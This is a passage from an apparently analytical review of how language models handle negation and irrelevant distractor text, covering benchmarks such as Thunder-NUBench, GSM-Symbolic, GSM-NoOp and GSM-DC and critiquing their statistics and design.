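|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The medium model does worse than the small one on negated questions because it is better at answering the original questions. It usually gives the original answer despite the negation, which is exactly the wrong reply. Accuracy can therefore fall temporarily as models improve. More recent results fit this account, since larger models within the same family now usually handle negation better.

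### Telling a negation from a contradiction

A model can react to "not" without identifying which part of a sentence it applies to. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests for this by having the model choose the exact negation of a sentence from four options. An invented example of such a sentence is "The Mill Street bakery, which opened in 1990, sells bread."

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard negation (correct) | The Mill Street bakery, which opened in 1990, does not sell bread. |
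| Local negation | The Mill Street bakery, which did not open in 1990, sells bread. |
| Contradiction | The Mill Street bakery, which opened in 1990, sells only flowers. |
| Paraphrase | You can buy bread at the Mill Street bakery, which dates from 1990. |

The contradiction and the original can't both be true, but both would be false if the shop sold only cakes. A sentence and its negation can't both be false, so the contradiction isn't the negation. The local negation has "not" in the wrong place, so a model that only looks for a negative word can't distinguish it from the right answer.

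The test has 1,261 questions, based mostly on sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers tried it with two sets of instructions, one that briefly defined standard negation and one that explained step by step how to construct it. The table gives the results for closed models that saw no worked examples. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Short definition | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
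| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.2% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% | 91.5% |

These are good scores, especially as the models were told to reply with a single letter and so could not write out any steps. Eleven people who took a 50-question sample with the step-by-step instructions averaged 78%. With the same instructions, scores for the chat versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, rose with model size, from 45.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 76.1% at 32 billion.

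The large effect of the instructions suggests that some errors came from not knowing the researchers' rules. Their definition of negation follows formal logic, so the negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he failed to do at least one of these. The researchers classify "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" as a local negation and count it as wrong. People who choose it have understood "not", since it conflicts with the original, but their answer is more specific than the exact negation.

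Weaker models often made this sort of mistake. With the step-by-step instructions, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct chose the local negation in 56% of questions about compound sentences like this one, compared with 33% of questions about sentences with a relative clause, such as "which opened in 1990". It got 48.6% of all questions wrong, and 71% of its errors were local negations. It chose the paraphrase, which means the same as the original, in about 7% of questions. So it had much more trouble working out what "not" applied to than telling whether a sentence had been negated.

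Most of this research is on English. *Thunder-KoNUBench* (Jung, So and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 models on Korean and found that they also performed worse when sentences contained negation.

### Whether models change their answers

Yoon, Lim and colleagues report much worse results from a different kind of test in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026). They took questions from six existing collections, of which two test factual knowledge, two require reasoning and two ask about pictures. They negated the questions by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" After removing versions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed the meaning in some way other than negating it, they had 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions.

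The researchers asked each question separately with and without the negation. They then applied three measures in sequence:

1. Accuracy on the original question is the share of ordinary questions the model answered correctly.
2. The answer change rate covers only the questions it got right. It is the share of these where the model gave a different answer after the researchers added the negation.
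3. The category preservation rate covers only the changed answers. It is the share that were the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about capitals.

| Model | Original question correct | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
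| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

If these averages over the collections held for a single set of 1,000 ordinary questions, GPT-5.6 Luna would answer about 523 correctly. With the negation added, it would change about 251 of those answers and repeat the other 272, or about half, even though the negated questions exclude them. Nearly all of the changed answers, about 240, would be the right kind of thing.

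The results varied a lot between collections. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 73.7% of its answers in one picture collection but 34.9% in SynthWorlds, which contains questions such as who did not influence an invented character's field of work. Larger Gemma models changed their answers more often than smaller ones.

Yoon and colleagues also found that models were more likely to repeat an original answer the more confident they had been in it, as measured by the average log-probability of its tokens. This held on average across the six open models, though the strength of the link varied between them. The result may seem backwards, since anyone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a place that isn't.

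This could happen if negation shifts the logits by about the same amount each time, which would overturn weak preferences and leave strong ones in place. In the earlier bakery example, adding "not" cut the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" from 2 points to 0.5, so "Yes" still had the higher logit. If the gap had been only 1, the same reduction of 1.5 would have given "No" the higher logit. Yoon and colleagues, who studied the internal workings of several open models, give a similar explanation.

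They also found that models give certain answers to negated questions especially often. For example, a model might often reply "Paris" when asked what isn't a country's capital, which is correct unless the country is France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and collection they compared, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also one of these frequent answers.

### Problems with the design

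Almost any place name is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but none tells the person asking anything useful. A listener who expects the question to have a point, as Grice's account predicts, may well take "not" for a mistake and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to check the quality of the questions but told it to ignore whether they sounded natural. They didn't ask people to answer the questions, so it's unclear how often a person would say "Madrid".

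This could also explain part of the link with confidence. A model is likely to be most confident about questions that are very common in its training text, and an added "not" looks most like a mistake in a question that people often ask without it.

But it probably doesn't explain everything. One collection, RippleEdits, uses unfinished statements instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". This doesn't ask for his occupation, and completing it with "association football player" makes it false. Models did no better on these. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 43.6% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 51.0%, both below their averages. Even when a question looks like a mistake, a careful reply would point this out instead of silently answering a different question. A good follow-up test would ask for "a city that is not the capital of Spain", which is a clear request.

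The paper doesn't report whether the models could write out steps before answering. Its analysis of the open models treats the answer as starting immediately after the question, which suggests that those models answered at once. If GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did too, their results may be a poor guide to how they perform when they reason first. Neither is the strongest model that its developer now offers.

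The low accuracy on the original questions makes the results harder to interpret. Even the best model got only 54.3% right, so the change rates leave out nearly half the questions or more, depending on the model. Excluding wrong answers makes sense because changing one wrong answer to another shows nothing about negation. But the remaining questions are the ones the model found easiest, so it was probably more confident about them. Models tend to repeat confident answers, so the change rate might have been higher on a broader set of questions.

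It also means each model's rate comes from a different set of questions. Gemma 3-27B has a slightly higher change rate than Claude Sonnet 5, but Claude answered more of the original questions correctly, so its rate includes some questions that Gemma got wrong. The table therefore doesn't show that Gemma is better at negation. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered correctly.

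The scoring has two weaknesses. A changed answer counts as a success if it's the right type of answer, even if it's wrong. If a footballer later became a coach, a model that switched from "footballer" to "coach" would pass, although the question asked what his occupation was not. The second weakness is that GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers, including its own. Its judgements matched those of human checkers 96% of the time, but the checkers looked only at answers from Gemma 3-12B, so that agreement doesn't rule out a bias towards its own answers.

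The contrast with Thunder-NUBench suggests that the type of test matters a great deal. GPT-4.1, an older model than GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the exact negation of long, complicated sentences 93.6% of the time. In that test, the model was instructed to think about negation, and the correct answer was among the options. In the newer test, the model had to produce its own answer, with no indication that the "not" was deliberate. Recent models can evidently identify a negated sentence when asked to, but they may not act on every "not" they read.

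### Training on negated examples

If models handle negation badly because they've seen too little of it, more examples should help. García-Ferrero and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models on negated sentences. Scores improved, but the models still failed to generalise. They concluded that the models were relying on superficial cues. A model trained on sentences built from templates could learn that "never" between two related words means "False" in one template without learning anything that applies to sentences of another form.

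So and colleagues trained smaller models to write the negation of a sentence, then tested them on multiple-choice questions in two ways. The first test compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four options as continuations of the prompt. The second required the model to reply with the letter of the right option. With the step-by-step instructions, training raised the score of Llama 3.2-3B from 44.7% to 76.1% on the first test but left it almost unchanged on the second (37.4% before, 36.4% after). The questions were the same, so whatever the model had learned about negation helped only in a format close to its training. Some other models improved on both tests, including Gemma 2-9B, which rose from 46.6% to 79.7% when replying with letters.

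Yoon and colleagues had more success with Gemma 3-12B, which they trained on questions from one collection, PopQA, and tested on the other five. Ordinary fine-tuning to give particular alternative answers raised its change rate on those five from 46.9% to 86.5%, largely because the model learned to repeat the same few answers. On new questions from PopQA, the most common answer in each category made up about 92% of replies, compared with about 9% before training. When the question excluded that answer, the model changed its answer 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training.

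Their own method enlarges the shift in logits that "not" already produces until some other answer is clearly ahead, without teaching the model a particular alternative. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the further ahead the alternative has to be. In the bakery example, "Yes" began 2 points ahead, so the method would aim to put "No" 2 points ahead. That requires a total shift of 4 instead of 1.5, or about 2.7 times the original effect. The method raised the change rate on the other five collections to 85.0% while keeping the answers varied, and the model's scores on general tests hardly changed. This is good evidence that the training can carry over to new subjects, but the results don't show whether it carries over to new ways of expressing negation, because all six collections used the same four expressions.

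In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues tested CLIP and similar models, which match pictures with text by turning both into lists of numbers and comparing them. Many of these models represent "a dog" and "no dog" in nearly the same way. When they had to choose the right caption from four, most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and larger versions did no better. On one set of photographs, CLIP got 82% of questions right when the correct caption described what was in the picture, but only 3% when it named what was missing. LLaVA, which combines an image model of the same type with a language model, did much better. Alhamoud and colleagues think this is because language models learn from text that contains plenty of negation, while captions usually describe only what a picture shows. To test the effect of training data, they fine-tuned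 CLIP on millions of captions that also mentioned missing objects. Its score on another set of photographs rose from 39.2% to 54.4%, whereas fine-tuning on the original captions for the same images lowered it to 34.7%.

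## Irrelevant statements added to reading passages and school maths problems

Distractor tests check whether adding an irrelevant statement makes a model change an answer that should stay the same, which is the opposite of the error that negation tests check for. Researchers used them in 2017 on systems that answered questions about short passages, and later on language models solving school maths problems. The maths results became some of the best-known evidence that language models don't really reason, but critics have since questioned both the statistics and the added statements.

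### Misleading sentences in reading passages

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, which contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a word or phrase from the paragraph. Most of the 16 systems they tested were neural networks built for this task and far smaller than today's language models. The best system at the time scored 84.7 out of 100, not far below the human score of 91.2.

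One reading passage says that John Elway was 38 when he won Super Bowl XXXIII, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added a sentence about an invented player to the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A system that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

They made these sentences out of the questions. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the steps were:

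1. Change some of the words so that the new sentence can't answer the original question. "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Turn the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay people online to correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

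Each question had up to five candidate sentences to add, and the main test used whichever one led the system to its worst answer. The average F1 score, which gives partial credit to an answer that shares some words with the right one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 across the 16 systems. Jia and Liang looked more closely at four of the systems. When the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the system had picked a phrase from that sentence 96.6% of the time.

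People's scores also fell on the main test, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from the scoring. Only the worst answer across five versions of each question counted, so people had five chances to slip. When Jia and Liang added a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, a fall of 3.4 points. The 16 systems averaged about 46.6 on that fairer test, a fall of nearly 29 points.

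The systems seem to have relied heavily on matching words. They did better when the question repeated an exact phrase from the original paragraph, and when the question was short. When one word in a long question is changed, the added sentence still shares most of its words with the question, so it looks like a good match. In another test, Jia and Liang searched by trial and error for any ten words, grammatical or not, that would mislead a particular system. The results were gibberish containing many words from the question, and they cut the average score of four systems to 6.7.

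Training one system on passages with distractors raised its score on the main test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the system scored only 39.2, barely better than the 34.3 of a system without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Some of the training on negated sentences had the same weakness.

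### An extra sentence in a maths problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems written in words. They picked 100 problems that a model could already solve with at least one style of prompt, and added one sentence to each, just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age now. They added that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which does not change the answer of 24.

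Shi and colleagues generated the irrelevant sentences from templates so that they could vary what made each sentence distracting. One problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for some fairground rides. A sentence about Jeanne's neighbour travelling 8 kilometres to the bus station mentions Jeanne, stays close to the topic of rides and contains a number of about the right size. A sentence giving the shoe size of someone called Ada as 1,000 does none of these things. The full set, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems. The researchers used 4,000 of them, about 40 versions of each original.

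The researchers tested two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. Given one example solved step by step, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems. The table shows its results after the irrelevant sentences were added, using the same prompt and three variations.

| Prompt | Problems solved | Originals solved in every version |
|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 72.4% | 6% |
| The same, plus permission to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15% |
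| A worked example that contains an irrelevant sentence | 76.8% | 14% |
| One worked example, taking the most common of 20 answers | 88.1% | 30% |

The very low scores in the last column partly reflect how demanding the measure is. If its errors were independent, a model with a 98% chance of solving each version would get all 40 right only about 45% of the time. The fall from 95% to 72.4% is a better guide to the size of the effect.

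Only some of the wrong answers used the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence was about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model multiplied $8 by 10 and then by 12 to get $960. With another, it multiplied $8 by 12 to get $96, as though Maria bought a bar every month. That calculation doesn't use the 10, so the added sentence seems to have disrupted how the model handled the rest of the problem.

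Added sentences lowered accuracy most when they were close to the problem's topic. With the basic prompt, the model solved 63.1% of problems with on-topic sentences and 80.7% of problems with off-topic ones. Sentences were also more distracting when they used names from the original problem, while the size of the number mattered less. Even off-topic sentences lowered accuracy by about 14 points compared with the original problems. This drop is hard to explain as a sensible reading of the question, because a person's shoe size doesn't affect how many fairground tickets someone buys.

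When the model answered each problem 20 times, at least one answer was right for 99.7% of the problems. This suggests that it was often able to solve the problems it got wrong, and that much of the damage was to its performance rather than its competence. The effect of the instruction to ignore irrelevant information also supports this, since it raised the model's score without teaching it any mathematics.

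### GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 newer models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers, most of them at Apple, suspected that GSM8K scores were too high because its problems had appeared in training data. They turned 100 of the problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks, and set rules for filling the blanks, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems, which they called GSM-Symbolic.

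They also wrote harder versions with an extra clause that does affect the answer. One template gives the price of a phone call as $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. The harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes. For GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looks relevant but has no effect on the answer. (A "no-op" in computing is an instruction that does nothing.) They gave every model eight worked examples first and had it write out its steps.

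| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One relevant clause added | One irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3-8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2-9B (instruct) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 77.4% |

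The paper is often cited for drops of "up to 65%". That figure comes from Phi-3-mini, which scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, a drop of 65.7 percentage points, or nearly four fifths of its original score. The stronger models lost much less, but o1-preview still scored about 15 points lower on GSM-NoOp than on problems with new names and numbers but no irrelevant clause.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowered GPT-4o's score by nearly 32 points, compared with only 1 point for a relevant clause, even though a relevant clause makes a problem longer and usually harder. Greater length therefore can't explain these results, and the difficulty lay in deciding what to do with the extra information.

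### How the wrong answer arises

In the best-known GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The task is to work out how many kiwis he has.

| Step | Correct | Llama 3-8B and o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 44 | 44 |
| Saturday | 58 | 58 |
| Sunday | 2 × 44 = 88 | 2 × 44 = 88, then 88 − 5 = 83 |
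| Total | 190 | 185 |

Both models' only error was to subtract the five small kiwis, which still count toward the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark did call for subtraction. An invented example is "She picks 88 apples, but five of them are rotten. How many can she eat?" A model that has learned to subtract after "but five of them are" will solve that problem, and most others like it, even if it does not distinguish rotten from small. Such a rule would be a shortcut in the sense used here. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe a similar pattern in which models tended to multiply when a problem contained the word "discount", whatever the context.

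GSM-Symbolic concludes from results like these that models don't reason formally and mostly match patterns from their training data. It accepts that this goes beyond memorising words, since a model can match fairly abstract sequences of steps. But it argues that a system that understood the problem would see that a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

The researchers also tried giving the models better worked examples. In one experiment, all eight examples were versions of the test problem without the irrelevant clause, so the model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. In another, the examples came from other GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clause. Neither set of examples noticeably helped Llama 3-8B. Some weaker models did much better after seeing the same problem solved eight times, which the researchers found notable but didn't explain.

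The failure in the second experiment is more informative because its examples show someone ignoring irrelevant clauses. In the first experiment, the eight examples didn't include the clause, which could make it seem more important because it was the only part of the final problem they didn't cover. Shi and colleagues had found that a single example of someone ignoring such a clause helped an older model, though only by about 4 points and with cruder distractors.

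### Whether the new numbers made the problems harder

Two groups of critics re-examined the statistics, focusing mainly on the smaller drop that appeared when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only names and numbers. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) tested each of the 25 models separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. The original set had just 100 problems. A model that can solve 85% of such problems could easily score anywhere from 78% to 92% on a set that size, so a drop of 5 points might be chance. When they analysed the models together, Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a decline.

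Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new problems could involve harder arithmetic. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the answer to the original problem was 14, but the new versions allowed only answers between 85 and 200. Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect by measuring how accurately two models added numbers of different lengths. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three calculations right was 86.6% with numbers closer to the original and 82.1% with the template's ranges. This gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's total decline of 5.9 points on the new problems. For Llama 3-8B, the gap was under 1 point. This is one template out of 100, so it shows only that arithmetic could matter for some models.

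Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open-weight models again, which gave them the result for every individual problem. They used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. In simplified form, it estimates the probability *p* of a correct answer as follows:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + u_t + bV$$

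Here *a* is the model's general level of accuracy and $u_t$ adjusts for how easy template *t* is. *V* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so a negative *b* means the model does worse on new versions of the same problem. Without $u_t$, the analysis would treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 unrelated problems.

By this method, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. That is fewer than the original paper implied but more than chance would probably produce, since 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold should give about one false positive if there were no real changes.

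Długosz and colleagues then compared the numbers in the two sets of problems and found larger ones in the new set. The difference was modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gap between the sets was 12 percentage points, in the share of numbers below a given cut-off. They then estimated the total digits in each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. When they included this estimate in the analysis, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

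They also asked these eight models to answer in other formats, such as writing a short program for a computer to run. For five models, the change was no longer significant in any of the new formats. The reasons seemed to vary. Phi-2 mainly had trouble with the arithmetic, but for Gemma 2-9B and the maths model Mathstral, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. Their results therefore support the pattern-matching account for a couple of models, but not for language models in general.

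Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied that larger numbers caused the drop in accuracy, because the models they checked were very accurate at this level of arithmetic. When they examined the calculations that Gemma 2-9B wrote out, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. But if a problem takes four calculations, those rates give a 95.7% chance of getting them all right on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new problems, which would explain about 2 of the 8 points that the model lost.

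In a revised version of their paper, they accepted that their results aren't significant under the assumptions Ivanova and colleagues used, but rejected those assumptions. They argue that anyone who really understands a problem should solve every version of it, apart from rare slips, so uneven results across versions are themselves a sign that understanding is missing. That seems too strict when a model has to do arithmetic without a calculator, but it is somewhat convincing when only the names have changed.

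None of this explains the results with irrelevant clauses. Długosz and colleagues left GSM-NoOp out of their study, and Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on it. GPT-4o's score hardly moved when the names and numbers changed but fell by nearly 32 points when an irrelevant clause was added, so harder arithmetic can't be the main cause.

### Whether the added clauses were irrelevant

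A more serious objection is that some of the clauses may not have been clearly irrelevant. School maths problems rarely include spare information, so readers expect even more than usual that every detail matters. Someone who reads that five kiwis were small may think they should be left out, and so answer 185 as the models did. The wrong answer could therefore come from a shortcut or from a guess about what the questioner meant.

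Another example that Mirzadeh and colleagues published asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". At $9 a loaf and $3 a muffin, the intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Donating a loaf doesn't change what it cost, but the wording makes the donation sound like a condition on the answer, so someone might understandably take it into account.

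The mistake is much clearer in the problem about school supplies. Liam buys items for a total of $291, at prices described as current. The task is to find what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The reasoning model o1-preview worked out last year's prices and answered $261.90. No sensible reading has Liam paying last year's prices today, so this was a mistake, and writing out the steps didn't prevent it.

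Apple hasn't released the GSM-NoOp problems, so outsiders can't count how many are of each kind. In March 2026, independent testers made their own set instead. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, 10 from each template, and had Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant clause to each, using the published examples as a guide. They removed the faulty problems and tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the remaining 945. Accuracy dropped by almost the same amount as in the original paper.

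They then asked another model, GPT-5.5, to classify each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the three models scored at most about 2 points lower than they did without the clauses, a difference the testers couldn't distinguish from zero.

The result for GPT-4o matters most because the testers used the version that was current when the original paper came out, so progress since 2024 can't explain why it failed on one set of clauses and coped with another. Its errors depended on what the clauses said, so an extra statement alone wasn't enough to mislead it. By contrast, the older models that Shi and colleagues tested lost accuracy even when the added sentence was about shoe sizes.

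One rejected clause, which was meant to be irrelevant, said that a later review had found three of a basketball player's baskets to be worth two points instead of three. This changes the player's total, so a model was right to use it. Claude wrote many clauses with problems like this despite specific instructions to avoid ambiguity. The original set may have contained some too, although Mirzadeh and colleagues may have written theirs more carefully.

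The replication also has weaknesses, including its small number of problems. If a distractor misled a model on 2 of 117 problems, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. That rules out a drop close to the nearly 32 points originally reported for GPT-4o, but a small effect is still possible.

The sorting also depended entirely on language models. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same clauses as GPT-5.5 and accepted 36% of them, about three times as many. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

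Agreement was low partly because GPT-5.5 was much stricter than Claude. If kappa was calculated on whether each judge kept or rejected a clause, two judges who accept 12.4% and 36% can't score above about 0.40, even if the lenient one accepts everything the strict one does. A kappa of 0.32 would mean that Claude accepted nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 accepted. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Claude kept, so the finding doesn't depend on using the stricter judge. But Claude was a poor choice of second judge, because it had written the clauses and was one of the models being tested.

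The biggest worry is that the sorting removed the hard problems along with the unfair ones. The testers list "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" as an ambiguous clause, but if a problem gives today's price, last month's price is plainly irrelevant. This case is very close to the inflation problem that o1-preview got wrong. A model that tends to confuse old prices with current ones may also label such a clause ambiguous, and the test would then drop the problems that reveal the confusion.

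Some of the accepted clauses were harder to ignore than others. One offered 15% off for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. To ignore it correctly, a model has to detect that the condition isn't met, and Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that models applied discounts regardless of context. Another clause made four of the boys in a problem siblings of some of the girls, which is much easier to leave out of a calculation.

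Testing people on the same problems could settle much of this. Jia and Liang tested people on their distractors, but neither the original GSM-NoOp study nor the replication compared the models with human solvers, so it's unclear how many people would also say that Oliver has 185 kiwis.

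## Irrelevant passages in harder tasks and long prompts

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), the replication of GSM-NoOp, found that irrelevant clauses lowered models' scores by at most about 2 points after the testers removed the unclear ones. Other studies report much larger losses, up to 80%, with harder problems, longer distractors or prompts full of unrelated documents. These studies vary a lot in how well they established that the added text was irrelevant.

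### Distractors that can't affect the answer

One way to avoid arguments about relevance is to have a computer program write the problems. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a test called GSM-DC. The program starts with a dependency graph, a set of quantities with arrows showing which are calculated from which. It picks out the quantities needed for the answer, then adds distractors, which may depend on the needed quantities but are never used to calculate them. Finally, it turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

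The table shows one of the published problems in simpler wording. The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has.

| Sentence | Value | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. | 3 | Yes |
| The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. | 4 | Yes |
| The Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. | 16 | Yes |
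| The Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets. | 4 | No |
| The Arts Campus has as many Seafood Supermarkets as the three needed quantities added together. | 23 | No |

(The real test keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5, so the expected answer is 1.) The seafood sentence mentions everything in the solution, but removing it would not change the number of Meat Markets. There is no doubt about what to count here, unlike in the kiwi problem, where a reader might reasonably wonder whether small kiwis count.

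Yang and colleagues tested six models on two- to five-step problems with 1 to 15 distractors. Their main measure, step accuracy, requires a solution to include all the needed quantities and no others, with every calculation correct. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

A model that works out the number of Seafood Supermarkets and then gives the right number of Meat Markets fails on step accuracy, although it has answered the question, so GPT-4.1's 98% failure rate on this measure doesn't mean that it got 98% of the answers wrong. Final-answer accuracy also fell as the number of distractors grew, but it stayed relatively high.

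Yang and colleagues also report that distractors hurt performance more in problems with more steps. They say the error rate grows in proportion to $m^\delta$, where *m* is the number of distractors, and estimate that δ for Grok-3-Beta rises from 0.11 in two-step problems to 0.49 in five-step ones. The estimate of 0.49 doesn't fit the step accuracies they quote. With that δ, an error rate that starts at 57% would pass 100% at four distractors, while the actual rise to 81% implies a δ of about 0.13.

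They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The table shows its step accuracy after three kinds of training.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16 to 22 steps, no distractors | 16 to 22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
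| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |

When the model was trained without distractors, adding them to the test lowered its score by 46 points. After training with many distractors, it lost only 4 points, and it did just as well on problems without any. So the model could learn to leave out irrelevant quantities. But the same program generated the training and test problems, and Yang and colleagues trained only this one small model. The results don't show whether the skill would carry over to distractors in ordinary prose.

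### Sentences about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added irrelevant sentences to problems. One said that cats sleep for most of their lives, another gave general advice about saving money, and a third asked whether the answer might be around 175. The researchers report that these sentences tripled the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, from 1.5% to 4.5%. The Decoder, in *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, wrote that one ordinary sentence can sharply increase a model's mistakes.

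The evidence for this is weak. In the 4.5% figure, a problem counts as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to go wrong. Three independent attempts with a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time, even if the sentences had no effect. It's unclear whether the 1.5% baseline allows for this.

The results for each sentence also differ from the paper's summary. The sentence about cats left R1's error rate unchanged and raised a smaller model's by about a quarter, whereas according to the summary it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The question about 175 did double R1's error rate, but it suggests an answer, so it isn't irrelevant in the same way. With only 225 problems and such a low error rate, a few mistakes could change these comparisons considerably.

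Rajeev and colleagues also checked by hand a wider set of altered problems that R1 had got wrong, and only 60% kept their original meaning. Checks like this matter because a search for added text that makes a model fail will also find text that changes the problem.

### Red herrings in graduate economics

School maths problems are now easy for good models. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) used 60 graduate microeconomics problems, on topics such as monopoly, pollution taxes and how people divide their time between work and leisure. Each has a single right answer and a full worked solution. Akimitsu describes the red herrings added to these problems as passages that look relevant but aren't needed and don't change the answer. The typical problem is 226 words long, and the typical red herring adds 37.

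The study has a two-by-two design. Each problem comes with or without its red herring, and the prompt either asks for a complete explanation or doesn't. Akimitsu gave all four versions of each problem to 38 models, five times each, for a total of 45,600 responses. Of these, 45,402 could be scored, and the rest were errors or cut-off answers.

| Prompt | No red herring | Red herring | Difference (points) |
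|---|---|---|---|
| No request for an explanation | 55.2% | 43.6% | −11.6 |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% | −13.1 |

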